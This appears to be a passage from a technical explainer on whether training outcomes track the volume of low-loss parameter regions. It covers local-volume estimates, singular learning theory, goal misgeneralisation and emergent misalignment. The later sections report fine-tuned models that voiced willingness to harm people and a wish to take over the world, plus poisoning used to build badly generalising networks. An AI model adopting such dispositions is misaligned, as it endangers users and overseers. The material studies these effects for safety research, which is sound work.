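6. Stop when f is so close to 1 that g has practically stopped changing.

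Pakman and colleagues reversed between three and nine weights at a time. They limited the walk to settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a range around the peak. Four or six walkers covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged settings. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

Among settings with no training errors, the counts fall steeply on both sides of a peak, so Guess and Check would almost certainly return a solution with test accuracy near the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of SGD and of full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. Both methods trained the same binary networks by storing a continuous number for each binary weight.

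The base network had 75,958 weights. A deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many neurons in its hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Each cell gives the results for 30, 300 and 600 training examples.

| Data and network | Accuracy of random solutions (%) | Lead of SGD (points) | Lead of full-batch gradient descent (points) |
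|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 |
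| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 |

For the base network on MNIST, random solutions scored 28.5% with 30 examples, while SGD scored 55.9%. With 600 examples, random solutions scored 75.0%, SGD scored 81.7%, and full-batch gradient descent scored 88.5%. At that size, full-batch gradient descent's lead over random solutions was about twice SGD's.

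All twelve leads shrank between 30 and 300 examples, but four grew again between 300 and 600. Three grew by about a point or less, well within the variation between training runs. The fourth, for full-batch gradient descent in the deeper network on MNIST, rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

The accuracy gap shrinks partly because all the accuracies are rising towards 100%. But for the base network on MNIST, the random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, though it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. So the results don't establish that typical solutions would catch up with trained ones if the datasets kept growing.

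Dataset size also cannot fully explain the original disagreement. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues found typical low-loss solutions 8 points ahead of SGD. With 300, Pakman and colleagues found SGD between 6.5 and 14.9 points ahead of typical solutions. Yang and colleagues used continuous weights and selected settings by their training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues used binary weights and required only zero training errors. A network can classify every training image correctly and still have a high loss, so the two groups measured different sets of solutions.

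Binary weights may also enlarge the gap, because they can leave typical solutions isolated, as in the binary perceptron. If isolated solutions are common in these networks too, a walk that changes at most nine weights at a time might miss many of them, and the visit counts for the solutions it did reach wouldn't reveal the omission.

### What width and depth do

Experiments also give conflicting results on network width and depth. Random solutions improved with width in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, but barely improved in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Adding layers made them worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments and better in Zhang's, and had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues'.

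*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* answers its title question for matrix factorisation, where a network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. In the experiments, the table is a 5 × 5 matrix, and the training data are 15 weighted sums of its 25 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the data. The true matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single row. The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. The depth is the number of weight matrices, and the width is their inner dimension.

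As the width grows, the entries of a product of random weight matrices become almost independent Gaussian numbers. The 15 measurements then carry no information about the 10 independent combinations of entries that they leave out, so Guess and Check does no better on those combinations than random weights drawn without using the data. The theorem covers linear networks and those with certain other activation functions, such as tanh, at any fixed limit on the training loss. But gradient descent from small random weights provably recovers the true matrix in a two-layer linear network if the measurements are suitable. This appears to be the first formal proof that gradient descent can generalise where Guess and Check fails.

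Greater depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply. If every layer stretches one direction twice as much as another, the first is about 1000 times as long after ten layers. A deep product is therefore nearly always close to rank one, and such products that also fit the measurements are close to the true matrix. The probability that Guess and Check fails shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. The proof assumes a linear network, a true matrix of rank one and weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. Guess and Check works here because the network's bias toward rank one matches the target, so it would presumably do worse on a target of higher rank.

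The failure of wide networks seems to contradict Mingard and colleagues, whose estimate assumed infinite width but generalised well. The results differ because the inputs differ. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's response to a separate input that has nothing in common with the others, so a wide random network produces unrelated columns. Two images of a 7, by contrast, share many bright pixels, and a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. Guess and Check can generalise from that similarity, but it can't find a hidden regularity, such as low rank, that wide random networks aren't biased towards.

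### Enough data to fix the function

With enough data, it no longer matters which solution training picks. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider networks with continuous weights that fit real-valued outputs exactly. They prove that a random solution computes the true function with probability 1 once the number of examples reaches

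(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the set of settings that compute the true function) + 1.

If the weights in the earlier example, f(x) = w1·w2·x, are now continuous and the true function is f(x) = x, the settings that compute it satisfy w1·w2 = 1. These settings form a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional space, so two examples suffice. Roughly, each new example removes a dimension from the set of solutions until almost all the remaining solutions compute the true function. If a network has a million weights and the settings that compute the true function form a set of dimension 900,000, the bound is 100,001 examples.

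The theorem requires noiseless data, a network that can represent the true function exactly, and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. It also assumes that the network fits real-valued outputs exactly. This constrains the weights much more than fitting class labels does, so the bound doesn't carry over to the image experiments.

### When a typical solution is a good proxy

A typical solution predicts the result of training most reliably when the data tightly constrain how solutions behave, because most solutions then behave alike. When the data constrain them less, a typical solution can still predict the result well if the loss and the optimizer don't add a strong bias. The experiments with 16 digits show that neither the number of weights nor perfect accuracy on the training data guarantees a good prediction.

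The forecast also depends on which solutions the forecaster counts. SGD on the cross-entropy continues after it reaches zero training errors, so a typical parameter setting at the final training loss should be a better proxy for its solution than a typical setting with no training errors. Including the loss made the prediction for the negative-margin perceptron match SGD. For deep networks, one could test this by measuring the volumes of both sets of settings in the same network, which would also separate the effect of the loss from that of dataset size.

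Predicting average accuracy is easier than predicting how often training will produce a particular function. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, the average accuracies of SGD and the Gaussian process differed by only 0.27 percentage points, but 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in a million draws from the Gaussian process.

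## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Wang–Landau sampling is far too slow to survey the solutions of a language model. It takes much less compute to start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. The network's local volume is the volume of the region around its weights in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. It plays the same role for continuous weights as local entropy does in the binary perceptron.

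### Averaging radii

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, estimated local volumes as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in the N-dimensional parameter space.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the loss exceeds a cutoff, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions, average r^N, and multiply by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

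The method counts only settings that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff. The average over all directions gives the exact volume of that region, but the average over any feasible number of directions is usually far too small.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in which half the axes have radius 1 and the other half have radius 10. This ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius √10 (about 3.16). A random direction in a high-dimensional space has a component along nearly every axis, and the short axes limit the distance r from the center to the boundary, so r is almost always close to 1.41. With 1000 weights, a typical value of r^N therefore gives a volume that is too small by a factor of roughly 10^350. With 31 million weights, it is too small by about 11 million orders of magnitude. The missing volume comes from directions that lie almost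 entirely along the long axes, which are so rare that no realistic sample includes one.

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose reduce this shortfall in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They sample flatter directions more often, then correct for this in the estimate. If the region were an ellipsoid with known axes, every sample would give the exact volume. For real networks, they estimate flatness from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight during training.

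The volume estimates are very unlikely to be much too high, because an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average exceeds the true volume by a factor of k with probability at most 1/k. So when two such estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the larger one is almost certainly closer to the truth. Sampling more often along flat directions gave larger estimates, but nobody knows how far below the true volume these still are.

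### One in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

Scherlis and Belrose define the region around a trained network as the weights that keep its predictions, rather than its loss, nearly the same. They measure the change in predictions by the KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, and set the cutoff at an average of 0.01. Changing a two-way prediction from 50% to 57% produces about this much divergence. They measure volume under the distribution of starting weights, so the local volume is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in the region.

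Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability at 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. The volume fell throughout training, steeply at first and then roughly exponentially. Scherlis and Belrose had expected this fall. The negative logarithm of the volume can be read as the amount of information needed to specify the network's behaviour, and that amount should grow as the network learns more.

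In base 2, the logarithm is about 1.2 billion bits. A file that stores 31 million weights at 32 bits each specifies the network completely with only about 1 billion bits, so the volume estimate may be much too low. The logarithm could also be this large because training has moved many weights far into the tails of the starting distribution, which would make the region improbable even if it were wide.

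### Networks trained to generalise badly

To find out whether local volume is related to generalisation, Huang and colleagues needed networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else. They produced these by adding a second set of images, the poison set, and minimising

(1 − β) × (average of −ln p over the training images) + β × (average of −ln(1 − p) over the poison images),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The first term rewards correct answers on the training images, and the second rewards wrong answers on the poison images. A large enough network can bring both close to zero.

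Huang and colleagues applied this to photographs of house numbers. The normally trained network classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%, although both were perfect on the training set. Using 3000 random directions and a loss cutoff of 0.1, they found that the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, radii only 9% larger are enough to produce this difference.

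Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with an image classifier of 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, even when they measured it on images not used in the poisoning. For much of training, however, its volume was larger than the normal network's. Its volume became the smaller of the two at around step 30,000, when the poisoned network began to do much worse on new images.

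These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they compare individual regions, and there may be far more bad regions than good ones. The house-number collection includes 531,000 extra images, which Huang and colleagues used for poisoning. There are 10^531,000 ways to assign ten labels to these images, and nearly all are bad. If the network can produce even a modest share of these labelings, the bad regions could together have more volume than a good region that is 10^10,000 times as large as each of them.

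### What it would mean for training to follow volume

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strongest version, training draws a network's parameters from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at particular parameters depends only on their density under the starting distribution and on their loss. They think this version is probably false for real networks.

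Their toy model shows one way it can fail. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½(h₁x² + h₂y²), and training starts from random points spread equally in both directions. After time t, gradient descent with very small steps shrinks x by a factor of e^(−h₁t) and y by e^(−h₂t). If h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4, the spread along x is about 20 times the spread along y at t = 1, and about 400 times at t = 2. If the density depended only on the loss, the ratio would be 2. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction eventually brings the ratio to 2, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steeper directions.

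The toy model describes how training outcomes are distributed within one basin, the region from which training flows to the same low-loss solutions. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version of the hypothesis more realistic, one that covers only which basin training ends in. Under this version, the chance of ending in a basin's low-loss part is proportional to the volume of the whole basin.

They also offer a version that allows for some bias. For any two low-loss regions A and B,

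ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(volume of A / volume of B) + ln(mean density in A / mean density in B),

where density means how many times more likely training has made a setting than it was under the starting distribution. This has the same form as the odds formula for schemers, with volumes in place of numbers of models and densities in place of reach probabilities. Before training the densities are all 1, so only the volumes matter. This version of the hypothesis holds that the volume term is still the larger of the two when training ends. Estimating local volumes gives only the first term, so it can't test this.

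### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how quickly volume shrinks as the loss cutoff becomes stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c, V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss is an ordinary bowl in N dimensions, λ = N/2. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss make λ smaller.

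The toy network f(x) = w1·w2·x shows the difference. Let both weights vary continuously between −1 and 1, let the target be the zero function, and take (w1·w2)² as the loss. The settings with loss below c form a thin cross along the two axes, with area 2√c × (2 + ln(1/c)). So λ is 1/2, and the extra logarithm appears because the axes cross. At c = 0.0001, the area is 0.22. For the bowl-shaped loss w1² + w2², λ is 1 and the area at the same c is 0.0003. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the loss (w1·w2)² to introduce the theory.

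The learning coefficient determines which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. After n examples, such a learner weights each setting by its starting density times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of its total weight, and Watanabe proved that for large n

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

with L now the lowest loss in the region. The second term is there because settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n receive almost no weight. The rest have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ ln n.

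If two regions have equal loss and their learning coefficients differ by 10, then with n = 10,000 the odds in favour of the region with the smaller λ are 10,000^10, or 10^40. The other region would offset these odds if its average loss were lower by only 0.0092. As n grows, differences in loss matter more relative to differences in λ, because nL grows faster than λ ln n.

The approximation leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n, including constants that can be enormous in a large network. If one of two bowls in 31 million dimensions is 1% wider in every direction, they have the same λ, but the wider one has about 10^134,000 times the volume. Odds of 10^40 are negligible compared with that ratio. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume itself rather than the rate at which it shrinks.

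The two approaches can also give very different values of λ for networks of similar size. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia 31M, its local volume shrank as if λ were N/2, or about 15 million. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, used the loss to estimate a λ of about 39 for a language model of similar size. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their stricter definition of unchanged behaviour removes many of the free directions, or that the Gaussian measure cuts them off.

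### Does gradient descent minimise free energy?

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects, and using the odds of 10^40 as a forecast assumes that it does.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) sets out a version of this assumption in which SGD at later steps behaves like a Bayesian learner with more data. Training should then favour a simple but less accurate solution at first and later switch to a more accurate one. If the losses differ by 0.01 and the learning coefficients by 10, the switch comes at n ≈ 9100. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a change of this kind. The networks began with a general method for regression problems and later specialised in the problems they were trained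 on. The measured learning coefficients supported this account, but many other theories would also predict that networks learn simple solutions before complicated ones.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control the outcome by changing the learning coefficient λ. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data fit two rules equally well: accept properly nested strings, or accept strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings such as "))((", on which the rules disagree, appeared only in the test. Wang and Murfet then added examples chosen to raise λ for one solution or the other, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

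| Training data | Measured effect on λ | Mean test accuracy (1 = always nesting, 0 = always counting) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With examples meant to raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With examples meant to raise λ for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks towards the solution whose λ had become relatively smaller. In the last case this happened even though the examples hadn't affected λ as intended. The experiment is good evidence that λ helps predict which solution SGD will select. It is weaker evidence that SGD samples from the posterior, because the added examples also changed the gradients used in training. Wang and Murfet also didn't test whether the frequencies matched the odds that the formula implies.

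Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks on a small classification task, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share with its share under an approximate posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, so it didn't sample from the posterior. The shares agreed closely after they adjusted the SGD frequencies for how easily training can move through each region. But they chose the adjustment's free parameter by checking how well their theory fitted the SGD results, so the agreement is partly due to fitting.

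Mathematicians have made more progress with Langevin dynamics, in which the added noise is equally strong in every direction. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how this process moves among connected solutions with zero loss. In the candidate he derived for the limit of small steps, the process drifts towards solutions with smaller λ and gets trapped there. He didn't prove that the process converges to this limit, and his methods don't cover the direction-dependent noise of SGD or networks with ReLUs.

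If a barrier separates two sets of solutions, the preference for small λ may have no time to take effect. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved that the average time Langevin dynamics takes to cross is proportional to

e^(h/ε) × ε^(λ − N/2),

up to a logarithmic factor, where h is the height of the barrier, ε is the strength of the noise, and λ belongs to the set being left. A smaller λ means a longer stay. With h = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at ε = 0.01 and 10^43 at ε = 0.001. At low noise, a run may therefore never leave the first set it reaches, however large the other set's share of the posterior. The outcome then depends on where training starts and which set it reaches first.

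### Sharp minima that generalise

Poisoned networks have small local volumes and generalise badly, but a network with a smaller volume can sometimes generalise better than one with a larger volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on all 60,000, then measured both local volumes using only the loss on the 60. Both networks fit those 60 images. The network trained on all 60,000 had the smaller volume, yet it classified about 98% of new images correctly, compared with about 68% for the other.

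Training on 60 images never produces the better solution, possibly because the region around it has a small volume. The wide region around the worse solution shrinks rapidly when new training images contradict that solution. The region around the better solution also shrinks, but it ends up larger. Across the MNIST datasets, the largest radius around the trained network was proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images. Going from 60 images to 60,000 divides the radius by about 3.6, which reduces the volume by some 55,000 orders of magnitude in a network with 100,000 weights.

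The pattern was less consistent on other tasks. When Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on modular arithmetic or on points arranged in spirals, the solution found in training sometimes had a smaller local volume than one obtained with more data. They suggest that these smaller-volume solutions may be numerous enough to have the largest total volume, but they didn't count them.

In modular arithmetic, local volume also shrank during grokking, when a network that has long since fitted its training data begins to generalise. This happened between 500 and 5000 passes through the data, as test accuracy rose sharply and training loss hardly changed. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a solution with a larger λ to one with a smaller λ, which seems to imply that volume should grow.

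The two accounts can both be right, because λ describes the limit of very small cutoffs and Fan, Sandlund and Ko used a cutoff of 0.01. As an invented example, suppose the memorising solution has volume c^10 and the generalising one has volume 10^(−30) × c^5, where c is the cutoff. At c = 0.01, the memorising solution's volume is larger by a factor of 10^20, and the generalising solution's volume becomes larger only when c is below 10^(−6). Cullen and colleagues also use λ only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing of the move between them to the optimizer.

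### A wide region with a small share

A solution can have an unusually large local volume and still be rare, as in a dense cluster. In the earlier three-class example for the binary perceptron, with N = 1000, each class C solution has about 10^30 times as many neighbours as a class A solution, but class A contains far more solutions. Someone who measured only the surroundings of a class C solution might wrongly conclude that it was typical because it had so many neighbours.

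The same mistake is possible with deep networks. An optimizer produces both normally trained and poisoned networks, so comparing them doesn't show how either compares with a solution drawn at random. Researchers could find out on very small datasets by measuring the local volumes around solutions from Guess and Check. If the regions around trained networks were far larger, these networks would be rare solutions in wide regions, like those that algorithms find in the binary perceptron.

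## Which of several fitting goals training selects

The counting argument is about goals, but most of the experiments so far measured accuracy or volume. To study goals, researchers train a network on data that fit two or more goals, then test it in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In test levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents mostly ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation,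 because the agents' skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

The score alone may not reveal which goal an agent has. The trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that cycled randomly through rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Describing the goal as "go right" is also an interpretation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. When the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

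Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Countless policies fit those levels and still ignore coins in most other places, so someone who gave every policy equal weight wouldn't have expected such a small change to work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

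In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior. Standard training needed a share of about 1% to produce the intended goal in one game but about 10% in the other two, so 2% isn't always enough. Part of the reason is that rare levels have little effect on the average reward. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the goals require different behavior in 1% of levels, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore stop at the wrong goal.

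Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. When they calculated this shortfall exactly, their most flexible method worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. The same method did worse than standard training in one game when they had to estimate the shortfall from the agent's own past attempts.

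### When the random seed decides

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find the line through either colour channel. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. When the choice was between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents with a clear preference split roughly evenly. The choice of channel seems arbitrary, though it accounted for only 56% of the variation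 in how agents chose between the gem and the red line.

A forecast of a single run would have to account for the seed. Volumes could at best predict how often each preference appears, and rare preferences are easy to miss. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, someone who trains 100 agents has an 18% chance of seeing one.

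### Rules with more room around them

The most direct evidence about volume comes from image classifiers. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined the label perfectly, then tested them on images where the four cues disagreed. Three architectures, each trained from ten random starts, relied mainly on colour.

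To compare colour with the cues that training avoids, Scimeca and colleagues trained a network on images where only one cue predicted the label. They then shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it on the ambiguous images, and recorded how large the shift had to be before the network switched to another cue. They also looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue.

| Cue | Weights needed to learn it | Rank in ordinary training | Rank by size of shift |
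|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The cue that needs the fewest weights has the most room around it, and training usually finds it. This fits the weaker version of the volume hypothesis, in which training runs end more often in larger basins. But the test measured distances around individual solutions rather than total volumes, and it ranked scale and shape in the wrong order.

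The loss may also contribute. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* studies a linear model in which a reliable feature alone could bring the loss to zero. Gradient descent still used a shortcut, which the paper attributes to gradient descent's preference for large margins.

When Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on the ambiguous images, so the networks had apparently also found a cue that nobody had labelled. A forecaster's list of goals that fit the training data could likewise omit some.

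### A narrow solution and a broad one

An experiment on a language model is closer to the worry about misaligned goals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. The data fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", and training produced the broader disposition. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

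In a forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues investigated why training a model on narrowly harmful data can make it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the broad misalignment completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

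Fine-tuning produced a narrow solution when the loss included a second term that penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's on non-medical subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general test questions, so the network can represent a narrow solution.

Soligo and Turner then compared narrow and broad solutions in three forms, all applied at layer 24. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's output. The others were small and larger LoRA adapters, which change a layer's weights by adding a product of two thin matrices. The comparison had three parts:

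1. Efficiency. They multiplied each solution by a range of factors, which changes its norm (its overall length as a vector), and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller norm. Even at its own best norm, the narrow solution had a higher loss.
2. Robustness. They replaced each solution x with √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε grew, in all three forms.
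3. Stability under training. They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned again.

A small norm and tolerance of noise are the closest available proxies for a large volume. As an invented example, suppose the measure is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 centred on no change to the model, and the broad solution has a norm of 10 while the narrow one has a norm of 12. The density at the broad solution would then be e^22, or about 4 billion, times the density at the narrow one. The broad solution's tolerance of noise suggests that the low-loss region around it is also wider.

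There are two reasons for caution. If the noise y has the same length as x, as it must for the formula to preserve the norm, a solution with a larger norm gets more noise in absolute terms, which could explain some of the narrow solution's fragility. More importantly, the counting argument compares models that fit the training data equally well, and these two solutions don't. The broad solution's lower loss could explain why training selects it, regardless of volume, and the return to the broad solution suggests that the loss decreases toward it.

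Surprisingly, general misbehaviour fits medical data better than medical misbehaviour does. In the comments, one of the post's authors suggested that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and that its occasional mistakes greatly increase the cross-entropy loss. For example, suppose the broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.90. Its loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11. The narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.95 on 95% of questions, but only 0.01 on the 5% it misclassifies. Its average probability is slightly higher than the broad model's, but its loss is 0.28. Another commenter objected that language models easily recognise medical questions. A third replied that even slight uncertainty, for instance about whether jaw pain is medical or dental, would lower the probability the narrow model gives the training answer. Nobody in the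 exchange had tested this explanation.

### Why a broad solution is within reach

The comparison doesn't explain why such a small change can make a chat model generally misaligned. The popular explanation is that pretraining on human text teaches the model about many kinds of character, and fine-tuning shifts it towards a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence from interventions. It identifies a few directions in the model's activations that were present before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated training subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the activations of a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

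*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona account. It found that models gave worse answers to test questions whose representations in the original model were closer to the centre of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It found no general direction of misalignment that transferred between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the evidence for each rival account comes from a different mix of models, data and training methods, so we can't use the existing results to decide between them.

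Both accounts attribute the outcome partly to what the model had learned before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions from the activations those questions produced before fine-tuning. They also tried to reach a less misaligned solution by varying the learning-rate schedule when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. None of the 29 schedules gave clearly better behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. Such a solution may still exist, as the narrow medical one did, but these schedules didn't lead to it.

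### Stopping earlier

How long training continues matters more. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. With both random seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies. Three others did so with one seed. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the increase in misalignment.

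Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven runs with broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically detectable. A small effect may have been present earlier without reaching significance. Still, a developer who stopped at that checkpoint would get most of the narrow skill with little of the broad change. The volume of the solutions at the final loss can't predict this, because that volume doesn't depend on when training stops.

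### The same answers under a different prompt

Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did much less harm when the user in the training data requested it for a security course. The code was nearly identical, but the request made it appropriate.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. They left the training answers unchanged and added a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained with the added prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when the prompt was absent, often still in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, similarly reports that a model trained on answers that were both playful and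 brief could learn the playfulness with almost none of the brevity.

In experiments on emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets. Broad misalignment fell sharply in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

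The broad disposition may remain available, however, since prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out misaligned answers from the inoculated models. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that even a prompt with no obvious connection to the trait can limit its spread. Models trained on misaligned chats under strange system prompts misbehaved mainly in the training context or when the strange prompt was present.

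In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the training prompt limits the spread of a trained behaviour to other prompts. They trained 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far the average activations were from those under the model's default prompt. They also compared how often the behaviour appeared under its training prompt and under others. The further the training prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to it, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

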